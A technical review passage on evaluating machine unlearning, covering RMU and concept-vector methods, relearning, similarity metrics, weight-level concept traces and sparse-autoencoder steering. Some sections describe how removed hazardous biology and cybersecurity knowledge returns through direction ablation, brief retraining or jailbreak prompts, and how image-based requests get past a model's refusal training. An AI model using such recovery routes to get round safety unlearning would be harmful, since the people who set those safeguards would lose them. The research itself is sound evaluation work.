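The table shows results for RAd in per cent. "Hazardous" is the average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, before and after unlearning with the concept vector.

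| Model | Behaviour tested | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Truthful multiple-choice answers | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 54.4 → 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | Negative sentences labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 54.4 → 26.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Naming a country's capital | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 54.4 → 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusing harmless instructions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 58.7 → 31.8 |
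| Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 64.4 → 41.6 |

In the test on capitals, the prompt contains a country's name but no request for its capital. The concept vector comes from comparing such prompts with ones that include the request. For mathematics, the vector represents the difference between prompts with and without five solved examples.

RAb had the opposite effect on several behaviours. With the truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 55.0 to 40.0. RAb with a random vector barely reduced hazardous knowledge in that experiment, leaving accuracy at 50.2%.

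The gain in mathematics came with a fall in Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 58.7%, and the model still kept much of its hazardous knowledge. The vector for naming a person's language reduced accuracy on capitals from 24.6% to 0.7%, although *Beyond forgetting* describes unrelated tasks as unaffected by the vectors for particular tasks. Random vectors sometimes did harm too. After one run with a random vector, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive sentences.

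The questions in these tests are neither forget inputs nor Wikipedia articles, so the training must have affected inputs outside both sets, even though the forget loss applies only to texts on hazardous subjects. A comparison of activations before and after unlearning should therefore include a third group of ordinary prompts and measure how far their activations move along the target direction. Otherwise, the activations on retain inputs could look unchanged even though the model refuses every harmless request.

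The researchers also added concept vectors to the original models' activations without any training. This changed truthfulness, but accuracy on hazardous questions and MMLU either both stayed the same or both fell. Adding the same vector to forget and retain inputs was not enough for selective unlearning, which depended on training the model to treat the two differently.

RMU's common target can also represent a concept. When the researchers replaced $cu$ with a multiple of the truthfulness vector in Zephyr-7B, the truthfulness score rose to only 56.1%, compared with 62.3% for RAd. Accuracy on hazardous questions was 24.9%, slightly lower than with RAd.

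### A low cosine with the original activations

Another experiment tested whether the target direction has to stay fixed. With one random vector throughout training, RAd lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous questions to 26.5%, and the cosine similarity between original and unlearned activations on these questions was 0.11. With a new random vector at every step, accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the cosine similarity at 0.98.

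The researchers attribute this failure to updates that cancel one another. The squared error in the loss supports this explanation, because the average of conflicting targets minimizes it. If the random vectors point equally in all directions, their average is zero, so the loss is lowest when each forget pattern stays in its original position. CUT also changed vectors during training, but the differences between its novice and expert prompts probably shared a direction that did not average out.

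The cosine with the original activations can fall to 0.11 even if everything in them is still there. If $\lambda$ is at right angles to a pattern, adding an offset along $\lambda$ nine times the pattern's length gives this value. So neither this cosine nor the cosine with the target shows whether a layer has lost the differences between forget inputs or only added a large common vector to them.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or out of reach

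The probe results for CUT seem to favour the view that the knowledge is gone. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained linear probes to predict the right answer on half of the hazardous questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The paper concludes that CUT does more than hide the information superficially.

A linear probe can find an answer in the activations only if the network has represented it there in a linearly readable form. If redirection at layer 7 stops later layers from retrieving a fact, their activations will not contain it even if their weights still do. CUT and RMU train only three layers, so all the weights after the target layer are the same as in the original model. Any knowledge stored in those weights is still present, although the model may no longer retrieve it when given a hazardous question.

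Removing a direction from the activations tests this without further training. For RAd models, *Beyond forgetting* used the difference between the average activations of the unlearned and original models as the direction. Removing it brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to the original level. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, reports that removing a direction also substantially increased an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, while control directions had no significant effect.

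These recoveries are evidence against a complete collapse. If all forget patterns coincided, removing one direction would leave them identical, and the later layers could not distinguish between questions. In the idealised picture with $t$ below 1, removing the target direction leaves each pattern's other components at $(1-t)$ times their original size, and the normalisation at the start of the next layer then enlarges them. So even a pattern that shrank to a tenth of its size can become usable once the common vector no longer dominates it.

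In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some evaluations meant to recover knowledge also introduce substantial new information into the model, which makes it hard to judge how well the unlearning worked. This is a greater concern for tests that train the model further than for tests that remove one direction, because a single vector that is the same for every question can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

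*Beyond forgetting* acknowledges that RAd and RAb may only mask knowledge. For RMU, the informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) attributes most of the loss of knowledge to "junk" flooding the activations, but finds that some knowledge remains inaccessible even after the junk is removed. The remaining loss could come from real damage in the three trained layers, or from input-specific distortion that removing a single direction does not undo.

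## Unlearning that further training reverses

Knowledge that a model no longer shows may still be in its weights, and briefly training the model again is one way to check. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this with several language models, comparing their activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after the renewed training, which they call *relearning*. If a little relearning restores the original performance, they conclude that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

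### Four kinds of forgetting

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Yi-6B to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems. They compared several unlearning methods. *Gradient ascent* (GA) reverses ordinary training, so the forget texts become less probable. One variant of GA also trains on retain texts, and another penalises changes to the model's outputs on them. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) penalises the model for giving the forget texts high probability, and another method trains it on random labels. Some models received a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in a row.

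Relearning consisted of fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget texts, retain texts or unrelated texts, using at most as much data as the forget set contained.

They classify the result by two differences in accuracy. Let $E_0$, $E_u$ and $E_r$ be the accuracy of the original, unlearned and relearned model:

$$\Delta_u = E_0 - E_u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_r = E_0 - E_r$$

Forgetting is *catastrophic* if $\Delta_u$ is large on both forget and retain texts, and *non-catastrophic* if it is close to zero on retain texts. Forgetting is *reversible* if $\Delta_r$ on the forget texts is close to zero, and *irreversible* if it stays large. The aim of unlearning is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

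The definition sets no numerical thresholds, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise ones would depend on the method and the task. In one GA run on Yi-6B, for example, relearning raised accuracy on the forget texts from 36.3% to 70.5%, still 8.4 points below the original model's accuracy. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether that counts as reversible.

### Principal components and parameter sensitivity

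Besides CKA, the researchers use two measures based on *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activation patterns vary along them. For A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the first component runs along (1, −1) and accounts for 75% of the variance. The second runs along (1, 1).

*PCA similarity* is the cosine between the first principal components before and after a change. It can drop even when no information is lost. If a change doubles the spread of A, B and C along (1, 1), the second component becomes the first, and PCA similarity falls from 1 to 0. CKA is still 0.82, and a new linear probe can recover everything a probe could before. Xu and colleagues interpret a value near −1 as a reversed direction, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −1 means the same as 1.

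*PCA shift* measures location. If $m$ and $m'$ are the centroids before and after, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the original network's first two components, scaled to length 1, the centroid has moved in their plane by

$$\sqrt{\big(c_1^{\top}(m'-m)\big)^2+\big(c_2^{\top}(m'-m)\big)^2}$$

The average over all layers is the *mean PCA distance*. Unlike CKA, it can detect a constant offset. For the three patterns, the offset (2, 0) gives a distance of 2. But the measure covers only two of a layer's thousands of dimensions. If the patterns had a third unit that was always zero, the offset (0, 0, 2) would give a distance of 0.

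The last diagnostic concerns the weights. The *Fisher information matrix* describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Because the full matrix would be far too large, the researchers estimate only its diagonal, which has one value for each weight $w_i$:

$$F_{ii} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x; w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

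Here $p(y\mid x;w)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct output $y$ for input $x$. They plot each layer's values as a histogram and interpret a shift toward smaller values as a loss of sensitivity.

Small values can have several causes, though. Suppose a model computes the probability of "yes" as $p = \sigma(wh)$, where $h$ is a single activation, and "yes" is the correct answer. The squared derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $(1-p)^2h^2$. With $h = 1$, it falls from 0.25 to 0.0001 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The weight then looks unimportant because the model has become confident and correct. The squared derivative is zero if $h = 0$, because then the weight has no effect on the prediction.

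### Accuracy and geometry after relearning

After a single unlearning request, all four diagnostics changed little in Yi-6B, and relearning brought accuracy on the forget texts close to its original level. The next table shows results for GA after 100 requests. Each cell gives the value after unlearning, then the value after relearning on the forget texts. The original accuracies were 78.9% on the forget texts and 65.5% on the retain texts.

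| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance, forget texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

The forgetting was catastrophic but reversible at the two lower learning rates and irreversible at the highest, where CKA fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there. The accuracies right after unlearning barely reflect this difference, since all three models had collapsed. The PCA distances do reflect it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that a large distance before relearning predicts poor recovery.

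The results for another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, contradict this. One GA run had a distance of 2.56 and recovered to 77.2% on the forget texts, while an NPO run with a distance of 1.26 recovered to 43.6%. Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because the distance depends on the scale of the activations. Qwen3-14B still had a forget accuracy of 75.2% at a distance of 25.9, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had dropped to 0.1% at a distance of 1.8.

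The learning rate may explain these recoveries better. The GA run on Llama used $5\times10^{-6}$ and the NPO run used $6\times10^{-5}$. Xu and colleagues list each relearned model under the learning rate of its unlearning run, which suggests that relearning used the same rate. Relearning at a high rate can itself damage a model. After six unlearning requests at $3\times10^{-5}$, using GA and training on retain texts, Yi-6B still had a forget accuracy of 77.0%. Relearning on the forget texts lowered this to 61.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 37.8% to 7.3%.

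The irreversible case in the table is therefore weak evidence of erasure. After unlearning, the model in that case scored 19.3% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives about 20%, and 0% on GSM8K, so it had lost nearly all its abilities. The attempt to restore them may also have used a learning rate that harms even a largely intact model.

The mathematics scores also depend on more than knowledge. Unlearning with GA reduced Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 80.1% to zero, and after six requests at the lowest learning rate, relearning raised it to 83.2%. But NPO at the same setting increased accuracy on MATH, a harder test, from 9.0% to 21.5% before any relearning. Unlearning mathematics is unlikely to have increased the model's knowledge of it, so the scores probably depend partly on how the model presents its answers.

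### When geometry and behaviour disagree

Representational similarity is an unreliable measure of what a network has forgotten. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models on text alone to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on images that contained harmful requests in written form. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 1%, but the activations for harmful images before and after training still had a CKA similarity of 0.95.

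This was an exception among the six combinations of model and training data. In the other five, lower CKA went with a stronger effect on the untrained type of input. Balaji and colleagues suggest that unlearning in LLaVA moved a decision boundary near the output without changing the representations much. But a high CKA is also compatible with other explanations, such as an offset that all the harmful images share. Comparing the centroids would test for such an offset.

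The low attack rate on the first set of images made the unlearning look more thorough than it was, and the high CKA may also have been the more accurate sign of what the model still knew. When the researchers showed the unlearned LLaVA written requests in a wider variety of visual styles, it failed to refuse 69% of them, and a safety classifier judged 16% of its answers harmful.

In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which behaviour approached the target but the geometry did not. They removed the influence of 3,000 training images from image networks and compared the results with networks retrained without those images. Their main score multiplies three terms:

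$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained network, so a score of 1 means their accuracies match on all three sets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the original ViT-Small scored 0.62. Combining gradient ascent on forget images with ordinary training on retain images raised the score to 0.93. For Swin-Tiny, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.975.

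However, the unlearned networks were not necessarily more similar to the retrained ones, as measured by CKA, than the original networks were. Zhao and colleagues infer that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal representations that retraining would create. They show the CKA values only as heat maps and do not compare two retrained networks with each other, so it is unclear how much of the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

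Such mismatches can arise in a network with two linear layers, whose output is $W_2W_1x$ and whose hidden activation pattern is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged but can greatly alter the distances between hidden patterns. In the first section's example, doubling one unit's activation lowered both RSA and CKA, but halving the next layer's weights on that unit would keep the network's outputs the same. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ can completely change the outputs without changing the hidden patterns.

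Geometry does follow from function under an additional condition. The squared distance between the hidden patterns of two inputs $x$ and $y$ is

$$(x-y)^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1(x-y)$$

Many pairs of matrices have the same product $M = W_2W_1$, but every pair with the smallest possible sum of squared weights satisfies $W_1^{\top}W_1 = (M^{\top}M)^{1/2}$. In these networks, $M$ determines the distances between hidden representations, and RSA on Euclidean distances can detect a change in $M$ only to the extent that the change alters those distances. Long training with a penalty on large weights pushes a linear network toward such a solution, but there is no reason to expect one after a short unlearning run.

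### One concept among a hundred components

Even when unlearning does remove a concept from a layer, an overall similarity score may hardly change. Suppose the patterns vary along uncorrelated components with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, and unlearning deletes component $j$ without affecting the others. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

With 100 components of equal variance, deleting one leaves CKA at $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 0.995. If only that component carried the concept, every probe for the concept performs at chance after the deletion. Deleting ten components gives a CKA of 0.95, the value for harmful images in LLaVA. RSA has the same weakness, since deleting one component gives a score of about 0.995 with squared Euclidean distances and a Pearson comparator if the components are independent and identically distributed.

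A concept with little variance is even harder to detect, because the variances enter the formula as squares. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation biases* that a network can depend on such a concept. They describe a small network that learned to classify two features of the same input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one, perfectly on new inputs. In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the network needed both equally.

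Suppose that the easy feature has 50% of the variance, and the hard feature and nine other components have 5% each. Deleting the easy feature lowers CKA to 0.30, but deleting the hard one lowers it only to 0.995. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the first few principal components separated inputs clearly by the easy feature and showed little trace of the hard one, so unlearning could remove the hard feature and leave both PCA similarity and PCA distance almost unchanged.

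Their RSA results come close to an unlearning comparison. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. A researcher who used RSA to compare a network before and after perfectly removing the hard feature might therefore conclude that the representation was intact.

Networks tend to represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, partly because they tend to learn the easy ones first. This gap narrowed when the hard feature came first in training. Networks that learn the same hard task can also represent it in different ways, because nonlinear features allow several solutions that are not linear transformations of one another. In another test, networks trained only on hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same input units.

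The high similarity scores after a single unlearning request in Yi-6B therefore show that the main directions of variation survived. Most of these directions probably have little to do with any particular abstract or piece of code, so the scores do not establish that the model still represented the forget texts. Testing for one concept requires measuring it directly, for example by tracking the distance between the average patterns with and without it. The evidence that the knowledge survived has to come from the relearning itself.

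### Recovery speed and the missing control

Xu and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy returned with different relearning data. In this GA run on Yi-6B, forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to zero after 100 requests. The first column gives the amount of relearning data as a percentage of the forget set's size, and the other columns give forget accuracy in per cent.

| Amount of data | Forget texts | Retain texts | Unrelated texts |
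|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Methods that do not retrain the model failed to recover the texts in the same setting. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or below with paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt, five examples from the forget set in the prompt, or weights stored at lower precision. If these had been the only tests, the texts would have seemed to be gone.

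The recovery after training on unrelated texts is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks. These texts cannot teach the model what the forget texts contain, but they could restore its general abilities, which GA had destroyed along with its memory of the forget texts. Abstracts and code have no questions to answer, so accuracy here is presumably the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, and a competent language model can predict many tokens in a text it has never seen. If a control model trained without the forget texts scored 65% on them, the recovery to 65.7% would show only that Yi-6B had regained general language ability, whereas if the control scored 40%, much of the recovery would have to come from surviving knowledge. Xu and colleagues report no such control.

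In the vision experiments, Zhao and colleagues used transformers retrained on the task without the forget images as controls. These controls still classified between 58% and 94% of the forget images correctly. Without this comparison, an unlearned network with 90% accuracy on forget images would seem to have forgotten very little.

Relearning on the forget texts combines recovery with fresh learning. To separate the two, the researcher can give the control model the same relearning and compare their learning curves. If the unlearned model reaches a given accuracy with clearly less data than the control, it has probably kept some of the material. Relearning on one half of the forget set and testing on the other also helps, because the model cannot newly learn facts in the second half that don't follow from the first. The control still needs the same procedure, since it may improve on the second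 half just by picking up the style of the texts.

Invented material makes such a control practical for a large language model. The TOFU benchmark, for instance, consists of profiles of fictitious authors, so a model that has not yet been fine-tuned on the profiles can serve as the control. Xu and colleagues also tested Yi-6B on TOFU, but they report only PCA distances for it.

A control would also help explain why some relearned models outperform the original. After unlearning with GA and then relearning, Yi-6B scored 80.8% on the forget texts, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can strengthen useful features. A simpler possibility is that the model scored higher because it had just received more training on the texts used to test it. Giving the original model the same training would show which explanation is right.

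Slow recovery is just as ambiguous. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues combined GA with training on retain texts, using WAGLE to restrict the updates to influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8%, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run, it fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated texts raised it to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic, although retain accuracy had dropped by 10 and 14 points in the two runs.

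They do not report relearning on the forget texts for these models. In the run shown in the table, training on the forget texts with 30% of the data restored the model's accuracy almost completely, while training on the other texts had little effect. A test with only those other texts could therefore have classified that model as irreversibly changed too.

An unlearned model may relearn more slowly than the control because unlearning has damaged it. To check for this, the researcher can teach both models material that neither has seen. If the unlearned model is slower at this too, its slow recovery on the forget texts is weak evidence that they have been erased. Restoring an answer by steering selected features avoids the problem of fresh learning because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, it can work only if the model still has usable features to steer.

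## Searching an unlearned model for traces of one concept

A similarity score for a whole layer can stay close to 1 when a single concept disappears, and relearning can teach a model what it was supposed to have forgotten. Researchers therefore also search the weights or activations for the concept itself. Finding a trace is usually easier than showing that the model still uses it.

### Concept vectors in the weights

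Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched the weights of the MLP blocks. For each token, an MLP block outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights, so they are the same for every text. The coefficient $m_j$ depends on the text and determines how much of $v_j$ the block adds to the residual stream. Multiplying $v_j$ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does for activations. For one vector in Llama 2, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call such a vector a *concept vector*. The concept directions in earlier sections come from activations instead of weights.

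The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo each contain 352,256 of these vectors. The researchers ranked the vectors in each layer by their average token score and discarded 30%. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a single concept, and the researchers checked the best lists by hand. They used only middle and upper layers, because vectors in early layers mostly stood for grammar or very general topics.

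This produced 130 candidates in Llama 2 and 245 in OLMo. To validate them, the researchers added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model about that vector's concept and five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially while the other answers stayed similar. The 105 vectors that passed in Llama 2 and the 180 in OLMo form the ConceptVectors benchmark.

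### What unlearning changed

Hong and colleagues applied several unlearning methods and measured how far each concept vector moved. They also compared each vector's top tokens before and after unlearning using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens the two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. To test behaviour, they compared the model's answers before and after unlearning using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that equals 1 for identical texts.

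The table shows results for Llama 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer text about another concept, MEMIT edits facts in the MLP weights, and Needle damages only the concept vector.

| Method | Token overlap | Distance moved | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
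| NPO, MLP weights only | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.266 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 6.533 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Each list has 200 tokens, so an overlap of 0.988 means gradient ascent replaced only about one token. Even the version of NPO that trained only the matrices containing the concept vectors hardly changed those vectors. RMU usually trains a few early layers, but Llama 2's concept vectors are in layers 12 to 27, so RMU may not have updated most of them.

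The answers changed much more, including those about other concepts. After gradient ascent, answers about other concepts had a BLEU score of just 0.169, so the low score for the target concept reflects general disruption as well as forgetting. A correct answer can also score low on BLEU if it is worded differently.

Fine-tuning can have a large overall effect even if it changes one vector only slightly, because it also changes the other vectors and the weights that set their coefficients. Measuring how far the other vectors in the same layer moved would be a useful control. If the concept vector moved no further than they did, there is little reason to think training targeted it.

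### Damaging a concept vector

Needle had a smaller effect on answers about the target concept than the other methods, but it was far more selective. In OLMo, its BLEU scores were 0.331 for the target concept and 0.786 for the others. This selectivity is partly a result of how the benchmark was made, since Hong and colleagues had kept only vectors for which noise has this effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), reported much lower scores for other concepts, 0.534 in Llama 2 and 0.447 in OLMo, so the side effects may depend on details of the procedure.

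Needle first adds noise to the vector, then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. In Llama 2, the damaged vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.194 with the original, which implies that the added part is about five times as long as the original. So when the coefficient is large, the block writes a long, mostly random vector into the residual stream. This could spoil an answer even if the original vector contained no information needed for that answer.

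As a control, the researchers damaged a randomly chosen concept vector, which barely changed the answers. But an unrelated vector probably has a coefficient close to zero on these questions, so adding noise to it would have almost no effect. Setting the concept vector to zero would be a better test, because it removes the vector's contribution without adding anything.

The target score of 0.532 also suggests that the model stores information about the concept elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and mention attention weights as one possible location. They consider changing the concept vector necessary but not sufficient for erasure. In a test of OLMo with jailbreak prompts, MEMIT, which edits about 44,000 vectors, did better than Needle, possibly because the knowledge was spread over several vectors. A researcher could remove all the known vectors for a concept together and then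 search the model again for others.

### Stored and used traces

A concept vector can remain in the weights without affecting the output. Suppose $v$ = (1, 0) and its coefficient is 2, so the block adds (2, 0) to the residual stream. If unlearning lowers the coefficient to 0, the block adds nothing, but $v$ is still stored in the weights, unchanged.

Hong and colleagues measured the coefficients for ten concepts in Llama 2, with ten questions about each. The average was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing other outputs), and 1.42 after DPO. An automatically generated jailbreak prompt raised these averages to 4.02, 3.51 and 2.92, respectively. They conclude that unlearning suppresses the stored knowledge and jailbreaks bypass the suppression.

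The evidence for this is only correlational. Gradient difference lowered the coefficient by 14%, which seems too little to explain the large change in answers. The jailbreak also raised the coefficient by about 1.5 in the original model, which had no unlearning to bypass. A direct test would restore only the coefficient in the unlearned model and check whether the correct answers return.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments of this kind, which restore activations or weights in unlearned versions of the same two models. Lee, Kim and Jo say in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) that these experiments showed that unlearning had changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the vectors intact.

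An unused trace can still matter if someone trains the model further. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, consider an unlearned network and one retrained without the forget data, which have identical outputs but different hidden patterns. They train only the output layer of each network, for one step on one example. This step changes the output layer's weights in proportion to the example's hidden pattern, so a unit that the output had ignored can acquire an influence. If they repeat this separately for every example, the squared differences between the two networks' new outputs, scaled by the step size and gradient, add up to

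$$\lVert \Phi_r\Phi_r^{\top}-\Phi_u\Phi_u^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

where the rows of $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_u$ are the hidden patterns of the retrained and unlearned networks.

Centring the patterns gives only a lower bound, because it removes any difference between their means, which also matters. Suppose the retrained network has the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the unlearned network has the same patterns except that the third unit is always 2. If the output layer ignores that unit, the outputs agree and CKA is 1. But the expression above equals 144, so the outputs can differ after a single training step.

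Dolgova and colleagues also prove that retraining can produce features the original network never had. An unlearned network may therefore differ from a retrained one even if no trace of the forgotten material is left.

### Restoring a forgotten class

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of image networks for traces of a class the networks were meant to unlearn. They call the result *deletion* if no layer represents the class any more, and *suppression* if intermediate layers still represent it but the output does not show it.

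Their tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that describes each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b_e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat h = W_d z+b_d$$

The first step computes a value for every feature and sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. The second reconstructs the pattern from the remaining features. The dictionary has more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active at a time, so individual features are often easier to interpret than individual units.

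The researchers fine-tuned an image transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They then made it unlearn birds from CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps from ImageNette. For each of these two classes, they selected the features that were most reliably active for that class and inactive for others, 20 for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. These features influence the network's output. Removing them lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by about half a point at most.

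For the restoration test, they ran the same image through the original and unlearned networks and changed the value of each selected feature $j$ to

$$z_{\text{new},j} = z_{\text{unl},j}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{orig},j}-z_{\text{unl},j})$$

They then reconstructed the pattern and passed it through the remaining layers of the unlearned network. If the network recognised the class again, they counted this as evidence of suppression.

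The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for seven of the 12 methods. "Retrain" fine-tunes the pretrained network again without the forgotten class. RandomLabel trains on wrong labels, and SalUn restricts updates to influential weights. SCRUB and Bad-T train the network to imitate or avoid the outputs of other networks. CF-K trains the last few layers further, while EU-K resets those layers before training them. On ImageNette, accuracy before steering was below 1% for all seven.

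| Method | Birds, before | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Petrol pumps, layer 8 | Petrol pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 43.4 | 99.0 |
| RandomLabel | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 96.3 | 33.2 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
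| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, whereas EU-K deletes it.

### What the steering contributes

The formula does not support such a clear distinction. If the selected features have the same values in both networks, the difference in brackets is zero and steering changes nothing. A network that represented birds perfectly in layer 8 but did not use that representation in its last layer would therefore show no restoration, even though it fits what Jang and colleagues mean by suppression.

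This may explain the result for EU-K, which usually keeps the earlier layers frozen. If layers 8 to 10 come before the reset ones, their bird features are intact and the test has nothing to restore. Comparing $z_{\text{unl}}$ with $z_{\text{orig}}$ directly would show whether the features have disappeared.

High restoration is also ambiguous because the researchers used $\alpha = 10$, which overshoots the original values. If a feature has the value 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned one, $\alpha = 1$ restores it to 3, but $\alpha = 10$ raises it to 21. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, often produce activations outside a network's normal range. Such activations can trigger computations that the network does not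 normally perform. For example, a later unit that responds only to values above 5 would not respond to the original value of 3 but would respond to 21.

The Retrain result suggests that this is a real problem. Jang and colleagues attribute its high restoration to features inherited from pretraining, and the network probably learned to recognise birds then. But unless its output layer came from the original fine-tuned network, it never learned which of the ten outputs stands for birds. Restoration may be high because training lowered the bird output for patterns typical of the other nine classes, so the network classified strongly steered patterns as birds by default.

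The steering values also come from the original network's response to the same image, so the test adds information to the unlearned network, which is the problem Feng and colleagues warn about. A successful restoration shows that the later layers can turn the supplied features into the right answer, but not that the unlearned network still produces those features.

Several controls would help to separate recovery from an effect that steering creates:

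- Repeat the test with $\alpha = 1$ and report how accuracy changes as $\alpha$ increases.
- Pass the reconstructed pattern through the network without steering, to measure the effect of the autoencoder alone.
- Add bird features of the same strength to images of other classes. If the network calls these birds too, the steering is enough to produce the answer.
- Steer with randomly chosen features, scaled to move the pattern equally far.
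- Run the test on a network that never saw the class, even in pretraining.

### Displaced activations

A dictionary of features can also give misleading results when activations have shifted. A feature that is active when the first unit exceeds ½ behaves like the fixed probe in the earlier example. After the offset (2, 0), it responds to all three patterns A, B and C, so the concept seems to be present in all of them. After the offset (−2, 0), it responds to none, so the concept seems to be gone.

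Jang and colleagues match the features of the two networks to each other, but this does not correct for an offset. A researcher could first check how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the unlearned network's activations, then subtract the centroid's shift and repeat the test. If the features reappear, the concept was displaced. The researcher could also train a new autoencoder on both networks' activations, although Jang and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can find features even in randomly initialised networks.

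Lee and colleagues' *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS) works without a dictionary. It copies whole activation patterns from the unlearned model into the original, one layer at a time, and tests how well the original then predicts an answer that unlearning should have removed. If the copied patterns still contain the information, the prediction gets only slightly worse.

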